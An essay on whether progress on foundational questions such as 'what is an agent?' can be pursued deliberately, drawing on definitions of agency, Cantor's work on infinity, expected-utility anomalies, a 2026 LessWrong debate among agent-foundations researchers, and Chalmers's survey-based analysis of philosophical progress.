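# Can progress on foundational questions about minds and agency be pursued deliberately?

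## Foundational questions and conceptual confusion

A foundational question asks what something basic to a field is, such as an agent, a goal, a mind or a computation. A biologist who wants to measure how much agency a cell has, or an engineer who wants to know whether a program pursues goals, needs some idea of what to look for. Roughly, an agent is a system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, but nobody has developed this into a definition that biologists, philosophers and computer scientists all accept. It is not obvious whether researchers can make progress on such questions deliberately, with chosen goals, explicit methods and organised collaboration, or can only wait for the right idea to turn up. The answer depends largely on why the questions are hard.

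Whether a thermostat, a bacterium that swims towards food or a company that sets its prices counts as an agent depends on the definition. In their 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because it has a temperature sensor and a switch. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists that definition alongside six later ones from computer science. One of these, from 2023, describes software that simulates believable human behaviour, including forming opinions and planning the next day, which no thermostat does.

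*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is an agent, because a thermostat compares the temperature with a setpoint without appraising what is significant. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the term "agency" for systems that deliberate with a model of the world, a standard that a bacterium presumably fails as well. In *Defining Agency*, however, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde treat the bacterium as a clear case of an agent. They require that a system distinguish itself from its surroundings, that it be the active source of what it does, and that it regulate its activity by norms arising from its own organisation. A bacterium qualifies because it builds its own membrane, powers its own movement and swims to keep itself alive. A thermostat fails the third requirement because a person chooses its setpoint.

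*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The company fits this definition well, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Suppose that someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

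These authors agree on how a thermostat works, and taking one apart would not change any of their views. *Agents and Devices* (2018) gives two descriptions of the thermostat that are about equally simple. One is a reactive rule (if the temperature is below the setting, start heating) and the other is a goal (keep the temperature close to the setting). As long as the device is working normally, both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so no record of the room's temperature could favour either.

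In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that before anyone can say whether a system is an agent, somebody has to choose where its boundary runs, which causal variables to include in the model of it, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Observation does not settle these choices. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Barandiaran and colleagues would reject part of it, since on their account an organism draws its own boundary without an observer. They also present their definition as a proposal that experiments and models may force them to revise. Evidence can therefore bear on the question,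 but only after somebody has proposed a concept. Whether these difficulties show that the concept of agency is itself faulty is disputed.

### Four ways to lack an answer

Sometimes a question is well formed, but people don't know the answer because they lack the means to find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness*, murder inquiries used to stall when the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, which gave them a new kind of evidence.

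Vagueness is superficially similar. Measuring a man of 1.8 metres to the nearest millimetre does not settle whether he is tall, because the ordinary use of "tall" leaves his case open. Somebody who needs an answer can set a cut-off, but this replaces the old question with a more exact one and reveals nothing about what tallness already was. Calling a question vague also risks dismissing one that has an answer. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though asking where it begins can sound like a joke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many physicists stopped working on whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as having no determinate answer.

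In a pure disagreement, people understand a question in the same way but answer it differently. Such cases are rarer than one might expect. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports a quarrel between the biologist Sonia Sultan, who regards the widespread existence of agency among organisms as a testable hypothesis, and the theoretical biologist James DiFrisco, who regards the claim that organisms devise their own goals as untestable. The quarrel is partly about the word "agency". Sultan means a capacity for self-regulation that involves no conscious desire, whereas DiFrisco takes the word's meaning from human talk of intentions and beliefs. If they used separate terms, some of the quarrel would go away, but they would still disagree about whether Sultan's notion explains anything that biologists could not already explain by genes and mechanisms.

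Conceptual confusion occurs when the concepts used to ask a question are faulty, so more facts alone do not answer it. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought the psychology of his day had this problem, writing that it had "experimental methods and conceptual confusion". Majetschak (2021), in *A misleading parallel*, traces the complaint to grammar. "I believe in freedom of will" has the same form as "I beat the stone", which tempts people to suppose that believing is also a process, but one inside the mind, and to investigate it. Yet it is unclear when a belief in free will would start or stop. If believing is not a process, experiments on the supposed process will miss the problem however well psychologists carry them out. Many psychologists would reject this diagnosis, as people usually disagree about whether a confusion exists while it lasts.

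### Eight plus infinity

It is easier to see what a confusion is in a case where mathematicians have found the way out. Nate Soares, writing in 2018 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, recalled wondering at the age of ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity. The puzzle runs as follows. Infinity is larger than any ordinary number, so adding eight to it should make no difference:

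8 + ∞ = ∞

If we subtract ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 8 = ∞, as we could with any ordinary number, we get 8 = 0. The same steps also give 9 = 0 or 1,000,000 = 0. There is a mistake somewhere in this reasoning, and more counting won't help us find it.

Galileo had noticed a related puzzle. There seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, since most whole numbers are not squares. Yet every whole number has exactly one square, so there cannot be fewer squares. He concluded that "more", "less" and "equal" do not apply to infinite quantities.

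In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor found that they could apply, given a definition. On his account, two collections have the same size exactly when one can pair their members one to one with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 0 to 7, the old 0 with 8, the old 1 with 9, and in general each old number n with n + 8. Every member of the enlarged collection then has its own partner among the whole numbers, and no whole number is left over. The enlarged collection is therefore the same size as the original, and the first line of the puzzle is true.

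The error is in the subtraction. Subtracting ∞ from ∞ should mean removing an infinite collection from another of the same size and counting what remains. If we remove all the whole numbers from the whole numbers, nothing remains. If we remove only the numbers from 8 upwards, eight remain, and if we remove the even numbers, infinitely many odd ones remain. The part removed can always be paired one-to-one with the whole numbers, so its size is the same in each case, but the remainders differ. "∞ − ∞" therefore has no single value, and we can't cancel ∞ from both sides of an equation. This problem never arises with finite collections, where taking any seven apples from twenty leaves thirteen.

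The old notion of size combined two tests. A collection was larger than another if it contained all of the other's members and more, and two collections were equal if their members could be paired off. The tests always agree for finite collections, so nobody had needed to choose between them. Cantor kept the pairing test and gave up the rule that a whole is always larger than its part. He could then prove that some infinite collections are larger than others, which the old notion gave no means of stating. For example, the whole numbers cannot be paired off with the points on a line.

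Mathematicians have since constructed an alternative to his repair, a measure called numerosity that keeps the rule about wholes and parts. Under this measure, the first line of the puzzle is false and the subtraction causes no problem.

Soares used the example to explain deconfusion, which he described as making people able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". By the age of twenty he could reason about infinity where the best mathematicians of 1700 could not, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had laboured to produce, not because he was cleverer. On this view, people can pass deconfused concepts on to others. *Deconfusion*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, uses the word narrowly for a branch of research on aligning AI and broadly for work on any subject.

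### A working theory with an open question underneath

A field can have exact mathematics and still leave its basic notion unsettled. The standard model of rational choice is expected utility maximisation. An agent assigns each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility, which measures how good the outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action:

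EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over all the outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the highest total.

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. If the mouse chooses right, it can succeed by not slipping when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left, which gives an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gives 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so the mouse should choose right. If the cheese were instead on the left with probability 0.9, the two values would swap, and a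 mouse that knew about the change would choose left. Kenton and colleagues take this kind of adjustment to be what distinguishes an agent.

The calculation assumes that the mouse is a decision-maker, that left and right are its options, and that it values cheese. Neither the formula nor the mouse's behaviour alone can establish these assumptions. If every outcome has a utility of 0, both actions have an expected utility of 0, so whatever the mouse does is a best choice. Abel and colleagues note that this trivial assignment is consistent with the behaviour of any system whose outputs an observer interprets as decisions, including a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out this assignment.

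Thomas Kuhn called the shared concepts, problems and standards of a mature science its "paradigm", and a result that the paradigm cannot accommodate an "anomaly". Astronomers using Newton's mechanics could calculate how Mercury's orbit should shift over time, and they found a small discrepancy that they could not explain. They could recognise it as an anomaly because they agreed on what the theory implied. Researchers who study agency in general have no such agreement. If a definition counts a thermostat as an agent, one researcher will regard that as a refutation and another as a pleasingly simple example. DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, whose critique Quanta Magazine describes, call biological agency "a concept without a research program". Some defenders of the idea concede that it still lacks a proper theory.

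### What deliberate pursuit would require

People can pursue a foundational question deliberately in more than one sense. One sense is choosing the question as a goal, rather than coming across it while working on something else. MIRI did this when it set out to resolve confusions about alignment and intelligence, hoping to finish before AI became dangerous.

Researchers may also follow an explicit method, which an individual can do without institutional support. Barandiaran and colleagues began with a description of agency that they expected few to contest, derived their three conditions from it, and then looked for the simplest kind of organisation that would produce all three.

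Someone may also organise people and money around the question. In 2018 MIRI was recruiting software engineers because it believed their work could now produce conceptual progress, whereas previously it had known how to use only an unusual kind of mathematician. It made this claim in a post written partly to attract applicants, so the claim is better read as an account of what MIRI expected than as evidence that the approach would work.

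Deliberate work on a confused concept can succeed only if there is a better concept to find, as there was for infinity. "Agent" might turn out to be more like "tall", which covers a loose range of cases and has no sharp boundary unless we stipulate one. Or there might be several good replacements that suit different purposes, as there are two workable measures of infinite size, in which case a search for the one true definition would fail.

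People also have to be able to recognise an advance while the work is under way. Cantor's is easy to recognise now, but his theory was controversial before most mathematicians came to accept it. MIRI acknowledged in 2018 that anyone judging its results would have to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. A group that cannot tell a clearer concept from a more elaborate confusion has no basis for deciding which line of work to continue.

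Directed effort also has to produce faster progress than undirected work would have. A success story does not show this by itself, because the concept might have emerged anyway from research on something else. A project built to find the concept might even have delayed it by drawing away people who would have found it sooner by chance.

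## Whether agency is a confused concept

Researchers who study agency disagree about whether there is a better concept of it to find. "We are confused about agency" is a common remark in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that developed around MIRI and tries to work out mathematically what agents are and how they reason. *Agent Foundations*, LessWrong's reference page on the field, begins by asserting that there are fundamental confusions about intelligent agents. Cole Wyeth, a computer science doctoral student at the University of Waterloo who works in the field, challenged the remark in a LessWrong post, *We are confused about agency*, on 17 February 2026. The post drew 37 comments, and one participant credited the main counterarguments to "Richard and Tsvi", who appear to be the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

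Wyeth thinks the phrase partly signals membership in a research culture, and that people usually offer it as a reason to delay AI until mathematicians have done more work. It is also unclear who "we" are. The remedy is teaching if some specialists understand agency and most of humanity doesn't, but research if everybody is confused. In the second case, somebody ought to have searched decision theory, economics, game theory, statistics and learning theory and found the necessary concepts missing. Wyeth expects such a search to find most of them, though he admits that he has not mastered all these fields. He puts about 65% on "confused" being the wrong description. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had looked through several fields and found few of the necessary concepts.

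Wyeth would rather have researchers name particular confusions. For example, nobody quite knows what it would mean for a powerful learning program to store its knowledge in a form people can read, or for one system to reliably let another correct it. He makes an exception for the researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on agency as a whole, because he thinks they are very good at it.

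### From flaws to a better theory

Ngo thought Wyeth had attacked the wrong claim. In Ngo's view, the study of agency already has a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, with enough anomalies and limitations to suggest that a much better one is "waiting to be found". He advised researchers to treat the clearest anomalies as clues.

One of the clearest problems with formal theories of agents is that they require an ideal reasoner to be certain of every theorem. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, list this problem, called logical omniscience, among the theories' known limitations. It follows from the rules of probability, under which a statement can never be less probable than something that entails it. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be just as certain of everything that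 follows from them. For example, the axioms entail that 8,051 is not prime, since 8,051 = 83 × 97, so an ideal reasoner must give "8,051 is prime" a probability of 0.

Now suppose that a stranger offers someone a bet on this number. It costs £3 and pays £10 if 8,051 is prime, and she has five seconds to decide. She can see that the number is odd and that neither 3 nor 5 divides it. About four in ten numbers of this size with those features are prime, so 0.4 is a sensible estimate. If her utility is the money she gains, the bet is worth

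0.4 × £10 − £3 = £1

and she should take it. If she had time to find the factors first, she would bet only when the number turned out to be prime, which gives an expected gain of 0.4 × (£10 − £3) = £2.80. She should therefore be willing to pay up to £1.80 for the extra time.

The ideal reasoner would refuse the bet and pay nothing for time to calculate, because it has nothing to learn. Under the theory, the woman's 0.4 is an error, but 0.9 would be an error too, and the theory cannot express that 0.4 is the better guess. It also cannot explain why anyone would stop to think. This is a serious defect in a theory of how agents decide, since every actual agent has limited time and memory. Researchers have made some progress on this problem, notably with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

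A second anomaly is that the theory excludes no behaviour. Setting every utility to 0 makes any behaviour a best choice, and *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows how to make it the only best one. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and set U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* is what the system would do after *h*, and 0 otherwise. One participant in the debate asked whether anybody could rule out, on theoretical grounds, that physics is an agent, given that moving bodies can be described as optimising a quantity called the action.

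So the theory does have flaws, but to argue from them to a better theory, Ngo must also assume that the flaws of a general theory usually have a common source which a better general theory would remove. The history of astronomy shows how hard this is to judge in advance. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's mechanics predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the discrepancy. Both anomalies were small errors in the predicted position of a planet, but only Mercury's helped to overturn Newton's mechanics.

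Some researchers expect the apparent problems with agency to be resolved within existing theory, as the irregularities in Uranus's orbit were when Neptune was discovered. *AIXI Agent foundations* is a series of posts on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to the simpler ones and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. The series is an attempt to state AIXI's supposed limitations rigorously within the existing theory, in the expectation that many can be repaired there or do not arise in practice.

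Wyeth also thinks that expected utility maximisation works well for ideal agents, but he doubts that there is any clean theory of bounded agents, which have finite time and memory. Different models might work for different aspects of their behaviour. His post belongs to the series *Meta-theory of rationality*, which is motivated partly by the question of how elegant the algorithms for intelligence are likely to be. He bases his answer largely on intuitions from theoretical computer science and on having found existing work better than he expected, and he offers no proof that a clean theory is impossible.

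According to a well-known argument, sophisticated agents will fit the single model after all. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. He has tea, and pays a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. He now has tea again and is three pence poorer. Someone who maximises expected utility cannot lose money this way, because if tea has a higher utility than coffee and coffee a higher utility than juice, juice cannot have a higher utility than tea. A competent AI would presumably avoid such losses, so it would presumably maximise expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales argues that this argument fails, and that the way it fails favours using several models of advanced AI instead of one.

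Gardner and Baulin draw a more radical conclusion. They note that broad formal definitions of an agent can include even soap bubbles, and suggest that AI researchers build frameworks around the dynamics of whole systems and investigate approaches that don't involve agents at all. Yet they keep a narrower concept of "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves and so far include only organisms.

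An anomaly might therefore lead to a new theory, a repair, a set of separate models or the abandonment of the concept. One participant tried to narrow these options with the correspondence principle, the idea that a new theory should agree with the old one wherever the old one worked. For example, relativity agrees with Newton's mechanics to better than one part in a trillion at the speed of an airliner. Similarly, a theory of agents with a computing budget *b* should approach the theory of ideal agents as *b* grows without limit. Wyeth replied that this shows what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to look like, but not that one exists.

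He is right about the logic, and the prime number example shows how weak the requirement is. Consider a reasoner that tries dividing by every number up to *b* and, if it finds no factor and has not yet tried enough numbers to be sure, assigns "prime" a probability of 0.4. For 8,051, it assigns 0.4 when *b* is 50, but when *b* is 83 it finds a factor and assigns 0. With a large enough *b*, it agrees with the ideal reasoner about any given number. But so does a reasoner that assigns 0.9 instead of 0.4 when it is unsure. The correspondence principle therefore doesn't supply what the theory lacked, which was a way to choose between them.

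Ngo also compared agency research today with physics before Einstein. A physicist who complained then of being confused about space and time would have been right, even though equations using both concepts made accurate predictions. Wyeth thought the comparison tortured, because Einstein was working on the definite problem that the speed of light comes out the same for observers moving at different speeds, and nobody would have told him to work on something more specific. Another participant pointed to the opening of Einstein's 1905 paper, which reads much like philosophy. Einstein asks what it means for distant events to happen at the same time. He answers that two clocks agree if, by their readings, a flash of light takes as long to travel from one to the other as it does to return. Observers in relative motion who use this test will disagree about which events are simultaneous.

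Einstein had a sharp conflict to work on, and he resolved it by replacing a concept that had seemed too basic to question. This fits Ngo's advice to start from the clearest anomalies and is compatible with Wyeth's advice to name specific confusions. They would still choose different ones, since Ngo wants the anomalies that reveal most about agency and Wyeth wants those that matter most for making AI safe, which he compares to landing on the moon. The Einstein analogy is weak evidence that a better theory of agency exists, since people remember Einstein because a better theory did turn up. Wyeth also doubts that most scientific progress outside physics has looked like this.

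### Biology without a definition of life

Wyeth prefers to compare agency with life. Organisms have much in common, including natural selection, DNA and thermodynamic limits, but they work through a vast range of mechanisms. He expects agency to be similar, with many kinds of agent solving common problems in similar ways. Biologists' inability to put life into a formula does not by itself mean they are confused about it.

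Biologists have never agreed on what life is. A definition that requires metabolism excludes viruses, which have genes and evolve but have no metabolism of their own and cannot reproduce outside a host cell. A definition that requires reproduction has trouble with mules, which breathe, eat and grow but almost never reproduce. Biologists still worked out how species arise, how traits pass from parents to offspring and how cells read DNA, because they found better concepts for what happens in living things, even without a better concept of life.

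Benson-Tilsen accepted the comparison but drew the opposite lesson from it. A liver cell and a nerve cell in the same body have almost the same DNA. They differ because different genes are active in them, and genes can switch one another on and off. If two genes each make a protein that blocks the other, a cell can settle with either gene active and stay that way. Somebody who studied cells in 1900 could describe the liver in great detail but, without the concept of gene regulation, could not ask how genes make liver cells different from nerve cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks such a person lacked fundamental concepts for understanding life. He argued that a large literature is not evidence that a field has such concepts, because biology had a large literature before Darwin too. After Linnaeus classified the species, a biologist might well have concluded that the confusion was over.

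Wyeth answered that biology before Darwin lacked even a partial explanation of where species come from, whereas the theory of agency is probably more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800. He said he did not know the history well enough to be sure. He also suggested that the doubtful period was short, since Lamarck was Darwin's contemporary and already had a partly correct account of how species adapt. That is mistaken, because Lamarck set out his theory in 1809, the year Darwin was born and fifty years before *On the Origin of Species* appeared. If a field can spend half a century with an elaborate but mistaken account of one of its central facts, Benson-Tilsen's warning has some force.

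But the warning applies too widely to show much about agency in particular. Benson-Tilsen guesses that biologists in 2026 are confused in the same way as those of 1900, though he cannot say exactly what they are missing. If every science always lacks some fundamental concept, that is no reason to think that the study of agency is more confused than genetics, or that its missing concepts are within reach.

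Wyeth said that one person could, with enough study, combine the existing theories into an account that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life. Benson-Tilsen called this a low bar and wondered whether they disagreed after all. Both thought that such an account would not be enough to align an AI, but they still disagreed about what to study. Wyeth thinks that somebody who wants to understand trust between people and machines should study trust directly, instead of asking what a mind is and hoping to learn about trust along the way. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is risky because a mind that can modify itself may discard whichever part the researchers have understood. He thinks they need a general theory of minds to know which parts will last.

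Practical success does not show which side is right. Since sequencing the first human genome in 2000, scientists have decoded hundreds of thousands more and linked many stretches of DNA to diseases. Aeon's *We need new metaphors that put life at the centre of biology* accepts the medical value of this work but argues that sequencing in itself did little to explain how the genome, or life, works.

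AI has a similar history. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that the 1956 workshop proposal that gave the field its name did not define intelligence, and that researchers went on to build very capable systems anyway. Scholars have since collected some 70 definitions. Nguyen doubts that more effort would produce a universal one and treats intelligence as a set of features, including learning, planning and efficiency, that each come in degrees. Geoffrey Hinton considers today's language models intelligent, while Yann LeCun rates current AI below a house cat, and Nguyen attributes such disagreements to people using one word for different features. Using separate words would make the argument more precise but would not end it. The lack of a shared concept has also been a drawback, because researchers in each programme have tended to judge progress by their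 own standards.

If agency is like this, the first condition for deliberate progress is easier to meet than it looked. There may be better concepts for the things agents do, such as reasoning with limited time or accepting correction, even if there is no better concept of an agent.

### A loose cluster, or a boundary somebody draws

One participant in the debate was untroubled by the lack of a definition. This participant saw agents as an empirical cluster of things that tend to share certain properties, such as learning and planning to steer towards narrow targets, with edge cases like any category. When challenged to classify a long list of examples, the participant counted a nematode worm, Amazon (the company) and a rocket steered with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates position from noisy measurements, as agents, but not evolution by natural selection. The participant called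 a thermostat "a very weak agent, or not an agent", and said it was only sometimes useful to treat the United Kingdom as an agent.

Many people would give similar answers about what counts as an agent, which is some evidence that the word refers to something. Their reasons are harder to identify. A thermostat and a rocket's guidance system both measure how far they are from a target and correct the difference, and neither has to learn anything, so these properties do not explain why only the rocket clearly counts as an agent. The participant preferred to discuss the properties of particular programs anyway. A critic objected that abandoning rigour means losing a great deal in AI safety. The reply was that this matters only for safety plans that depend on a precise definition of agency, most of which are bad for other reasons.

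*Agency is not a natural kind* makes a related claim. A natural kind is a category that follows divisions in nature instead of human interests. Gold is the usual example, since every atom of gold has 79 protons and no other atom does. A commenter objected that on W. V. Quine's view, under which kinds are justified by their usefulness in our scientific theories, agency does about as well as many concepts in biology. Agency may not be like gold, but ecologists successfully use the concept "predator", which isn't like gold either. A standard strict enough to exclude agency might also exclude many of these biological concepts.

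Another participant blamed the confusion on boundaries, and argued that where an agent stops and its surroundings begin depends on somebody's model of the world, so anyone who looks for an account of agents that does not depend on an observer will end up confused. Abel and colleagues make a similar but more careful argument about frames. Someone replied that the molecules of a chair are bound to one another far more strongly than to the floor it stands on, and that anybody who measured the bonds would find the difference. Similarly, far more information flows within each of two people's brains than passes between them when they exchange comments online. The first participant answered that measuring anything already requires a model, and that nobody can check what separations exist apart from all models.

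That answer may be correct, but it is equally true of chairs and planets, so it does not show that agency is a specially confused concept. The example of the chair does not settle the question either, because no gap in the strength of chemical bonds surrounds a company. A company's limits lie in contracts and ownership, and some of its staff may exchange more information with customers than with one another. The world contains many real gaps, and someone still has to decide which of them matter for agency. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle use anthropology and sociology to question an assumption behind the whole dispute, that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, drawing the boundary more carefully will not help much.

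### Causes and constitution

Suppose biologists traced the activity of all 302 neurons in the nematode *C. elegans* and could predict every turn it makes on its way to food. They would have a full causal account of its movements but, as with the thermostat, might still not know whether the worm is pursuing a goal or merely moving in a way that brings it to the food.

The philosopher John McDowell distinguishes explanations of what enables an animal to have a mind from explanations of what having a mind consists in. Neuroscience supplies the first kind. Philosophers who accept the distinction can argue that no theory in the language of physics and mathematics will supply the second kind for agency. On this argument, a definition that uses words like "goal", "error" or "success" assumes what it was meant to explain, while a definition that avoids them cannot distinguish a worm that fails to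 reach its food from a stone that stops halfway down a hill but has not failed at anything.

On this view, asking for a definition of agency is itself the confusion, and people should stop asking for one. Engineers and doctors would lose nothing, since they need only the causal account. Ngo's better paradigm could still arrive, but it would explain how agents work without settling what makes something an agent.

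This objection does not apply to every "what is it?" question. Physicists asked what heat is, and by studying molecular motion they found an answer, not just a list of things that make bodies hot. Defenders of the objection can reply that heat has no standard of success, whereas an agent can do well or badly at what it is trying to do.

Barandiaran and colleagues would answer with their bacterium. Its organisation falls apart unless it feeds, so on their account starving is a failure whatever an observer thinks. An obvious objection is that falling apart is just one more thing that happens to molecules. To call it a failure, we have to say that the bacterium needs to hold together, and "needs" looks like another word the definition was supposed to explain. Their defenders can answer that need just is this dependence of the organisation on its own activity, much as heat is molecular motion.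 The two sides disagree about whether that identification explains the standard or only renames it, and a complete map of the worm's neurons would not change either side's view.

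## How to tell whether a conceptual question has advanced

If a complete map of the worm's neurons would not help resolve the dispute about agency, researchers need some other sign of progress. The most obvious one is agreement. Around 1900 some chemists and physicists still doubted that atoms exist, and hardly anyone does now. Philosophy has worked on foundational questions for longer than any other field. The philosopher David Chalmers applied this test to it in *Why Isn’t There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) and concluded that it has reached much less agreement than the sciences.

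Chalmers measures progress as collective convergence to the truth, which means that a community increasingly agrees on the true answer to a question. Convergence counts as large if it matches what mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology achieved on their own big questions over the same period. A field's big questions are the ones its members consider big at the time. People usually disagree about such questions while they are big, so any field would look bad if judged at a single point in time. Chalmers therefore looks at how agreement changes.

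His argument has two premises. The empirical premise is that philosophers have not reached large collective convergence on the big questions of their field, such as how mind and body are related or whether we have free will. The bridging premise is that without large convergence, there has not been large convergence to the truth. It follows that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than scientists have about theirs.

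The bridging premise could be false, even though it sounds like a tautology, because "large" means "as large as in the sciences". If scientists had converged strongly on falsehoods and philosophers weakly on truths, philosophy would have less convergence than science but more convergence to the truth. Chalmers considers this unlikely. Most scientific theories eventually turn out to be wrong in some way, but he suggests asking coarser questions with a few options that cover every possibility. For example, every early theory of the atom was wrong in its details, but the people who answered "yes" to "does matter consist of atoms?" were right.

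### What the surveys found

The evidence for the empirical premise comes partly from a survey that Chalmers ran with David Bourget in 2009. They put 30 questions to the philosophers at 99 leading departments, most of them in the English-speaking analytic tradition, and about 47% of roughly 2,000 recipients replied. The view that there is an external world and we can know about it had 82% support, and no other view had more than 80%. Scientific realism had 75%, atheism 73%, and the view that we can know some things without relying on experience 71%. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60%.

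In a footnote, Chalmers suggests measuring agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which equals

1 − Do/De

Here Do is how often respondents disagree with one another, and De is how often they would disagree by chance. The result is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance. He did not calculate the values for the survey, so the arithmetic that follows is not his. It leaves out people who took neither side and assumes that chance would split the rest evenly, so that two people would disagree half the time.

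In 2009, 57% of respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that the mind is physical, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Among those who took a side, 67.9% were therefore physicalists and 32.1% were not. Two people drawn at random from this group will disagree if one is a physicalist and the other isn't, which has a probability of 2 × 0.679 × 0.321 = 0.436. Agreement is then

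1 − 0.436/0.5 ≈ 0.13

A majority of more than two to one can be only about an eighth of the way from chance to unanimity. On the existence of God, 73% favoured atheism and 15% theism. The probability that two people disagree is 0.283, which puts agreement at about 0.43 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (unanimity).

The measure gives near-unanimity a much higher score than a clear majority, as Chalmers wants. If support for a view rises from 79% to 99%, agreement rises from 0.34 to 0.96. But if support rises from 40% to 60%, agreement stays at 0.04, even though the majority has changed sides. Tracking convergence therefore requires a version of the measure tied to a particular answer, which Chalmers also proposes. Leaving out undecided respondents matters too, since they made up 16% of respondents on the mind and 13% on God, but nearly half on some other questions.

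One survey cannot show whether philosophers are converging. Chalmers wished for similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, and for equivalents in physics and biology, none of which exist. A second survey of philosophers, from 2020, repeated the first survey's 30 questions and added 70 more. It found 52% for physicalism and 32% against. Despite the apparent decline, these headline figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the second survey covered a much wider group of departments and handled skipped questions differently.

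A fairer comparison uses 100 departments similar to those surveyed in 2009, where 648 of 2,407 philosophers took part. The researchers measured the swing towards each view, which is the change in its lead over the average support for all the options. The largest swing was 7.5 points against invariantism, the view that the standard for counting as knowing something is the same in every context. Non-classical logic gained 6.7 points. Some swings favoured a view that was already ahead, such as the compatibility of free will with determinism (3.5 points), while others favoured a minority view, such as not diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one (3.1 points). The leading answer changed on two questions, including whether aesthetic value is objective, where the subjective view overtook the objective one.

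Philosophers do not seem to have moved closer to agreement between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, though eleven years is a short time and the lower response rate in 2020 may account for some of the movement. The views of people who answered both surveys shifted even less, mostly by under two points. These are net figures, so two philosophers who swapped sides would cancel out. Much of the difference between the shifts among departments and individuals seems to come from younger philosophers, who had not taken the first survey.

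### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

Chalmers compares progress in mathematics and philosophy over a longer period. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set out in 1900, and have partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and have come close on almost none of them.

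The comparison is not quite fair, because Hilbert deliberately looked for problems that were difficult but not inaccessible, whereas Russell was writing an introduction for general readers and chose questions that had puzzled people for centuries. A philosopher who had tried to list 23 tractable problems in 1912 would probably have a better record than Russell's.

Hilbert's first problem also shows that mathematicians can agree about a proof while a conceptual question remains open. Cantor conjectured that no infinite collection is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither refute this conjecture nor prove it. Nobody disputes their proofs. But in the 2020 survey, 38% of philosophers said that the conjecture is nevertheless definitely true or false, 29%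 said that it is neither, and the rest gave some other answer.

Another objection is that answered questions stop counting as philosophy. Russell observed that people start calling a subject a science once definite knowledge of it becomes possible. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman (2026) wrote that philosophers had disagreed for millennia about every significant question in their subject. A reader called this a selection effect. Philosophers used to ask whether matter consists of atoms and whether the complexity of living things requires a designer, and people have made enormous progress on both questions.

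Chalmers accepts that this explains part of the difference. But psychology split off from philosophy without settling how mind and body are related, and linguistics did so without settling the deepest questions about meaning. The departure of the answerable questions also doesn't explain why the remaining ones are so hard. Still, the objection matters for judging research on agency, because if such research succeeds, its results may end up in computer science or biology courses, and a survey of philosophers might not register them.

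### Why arguments do not settle things

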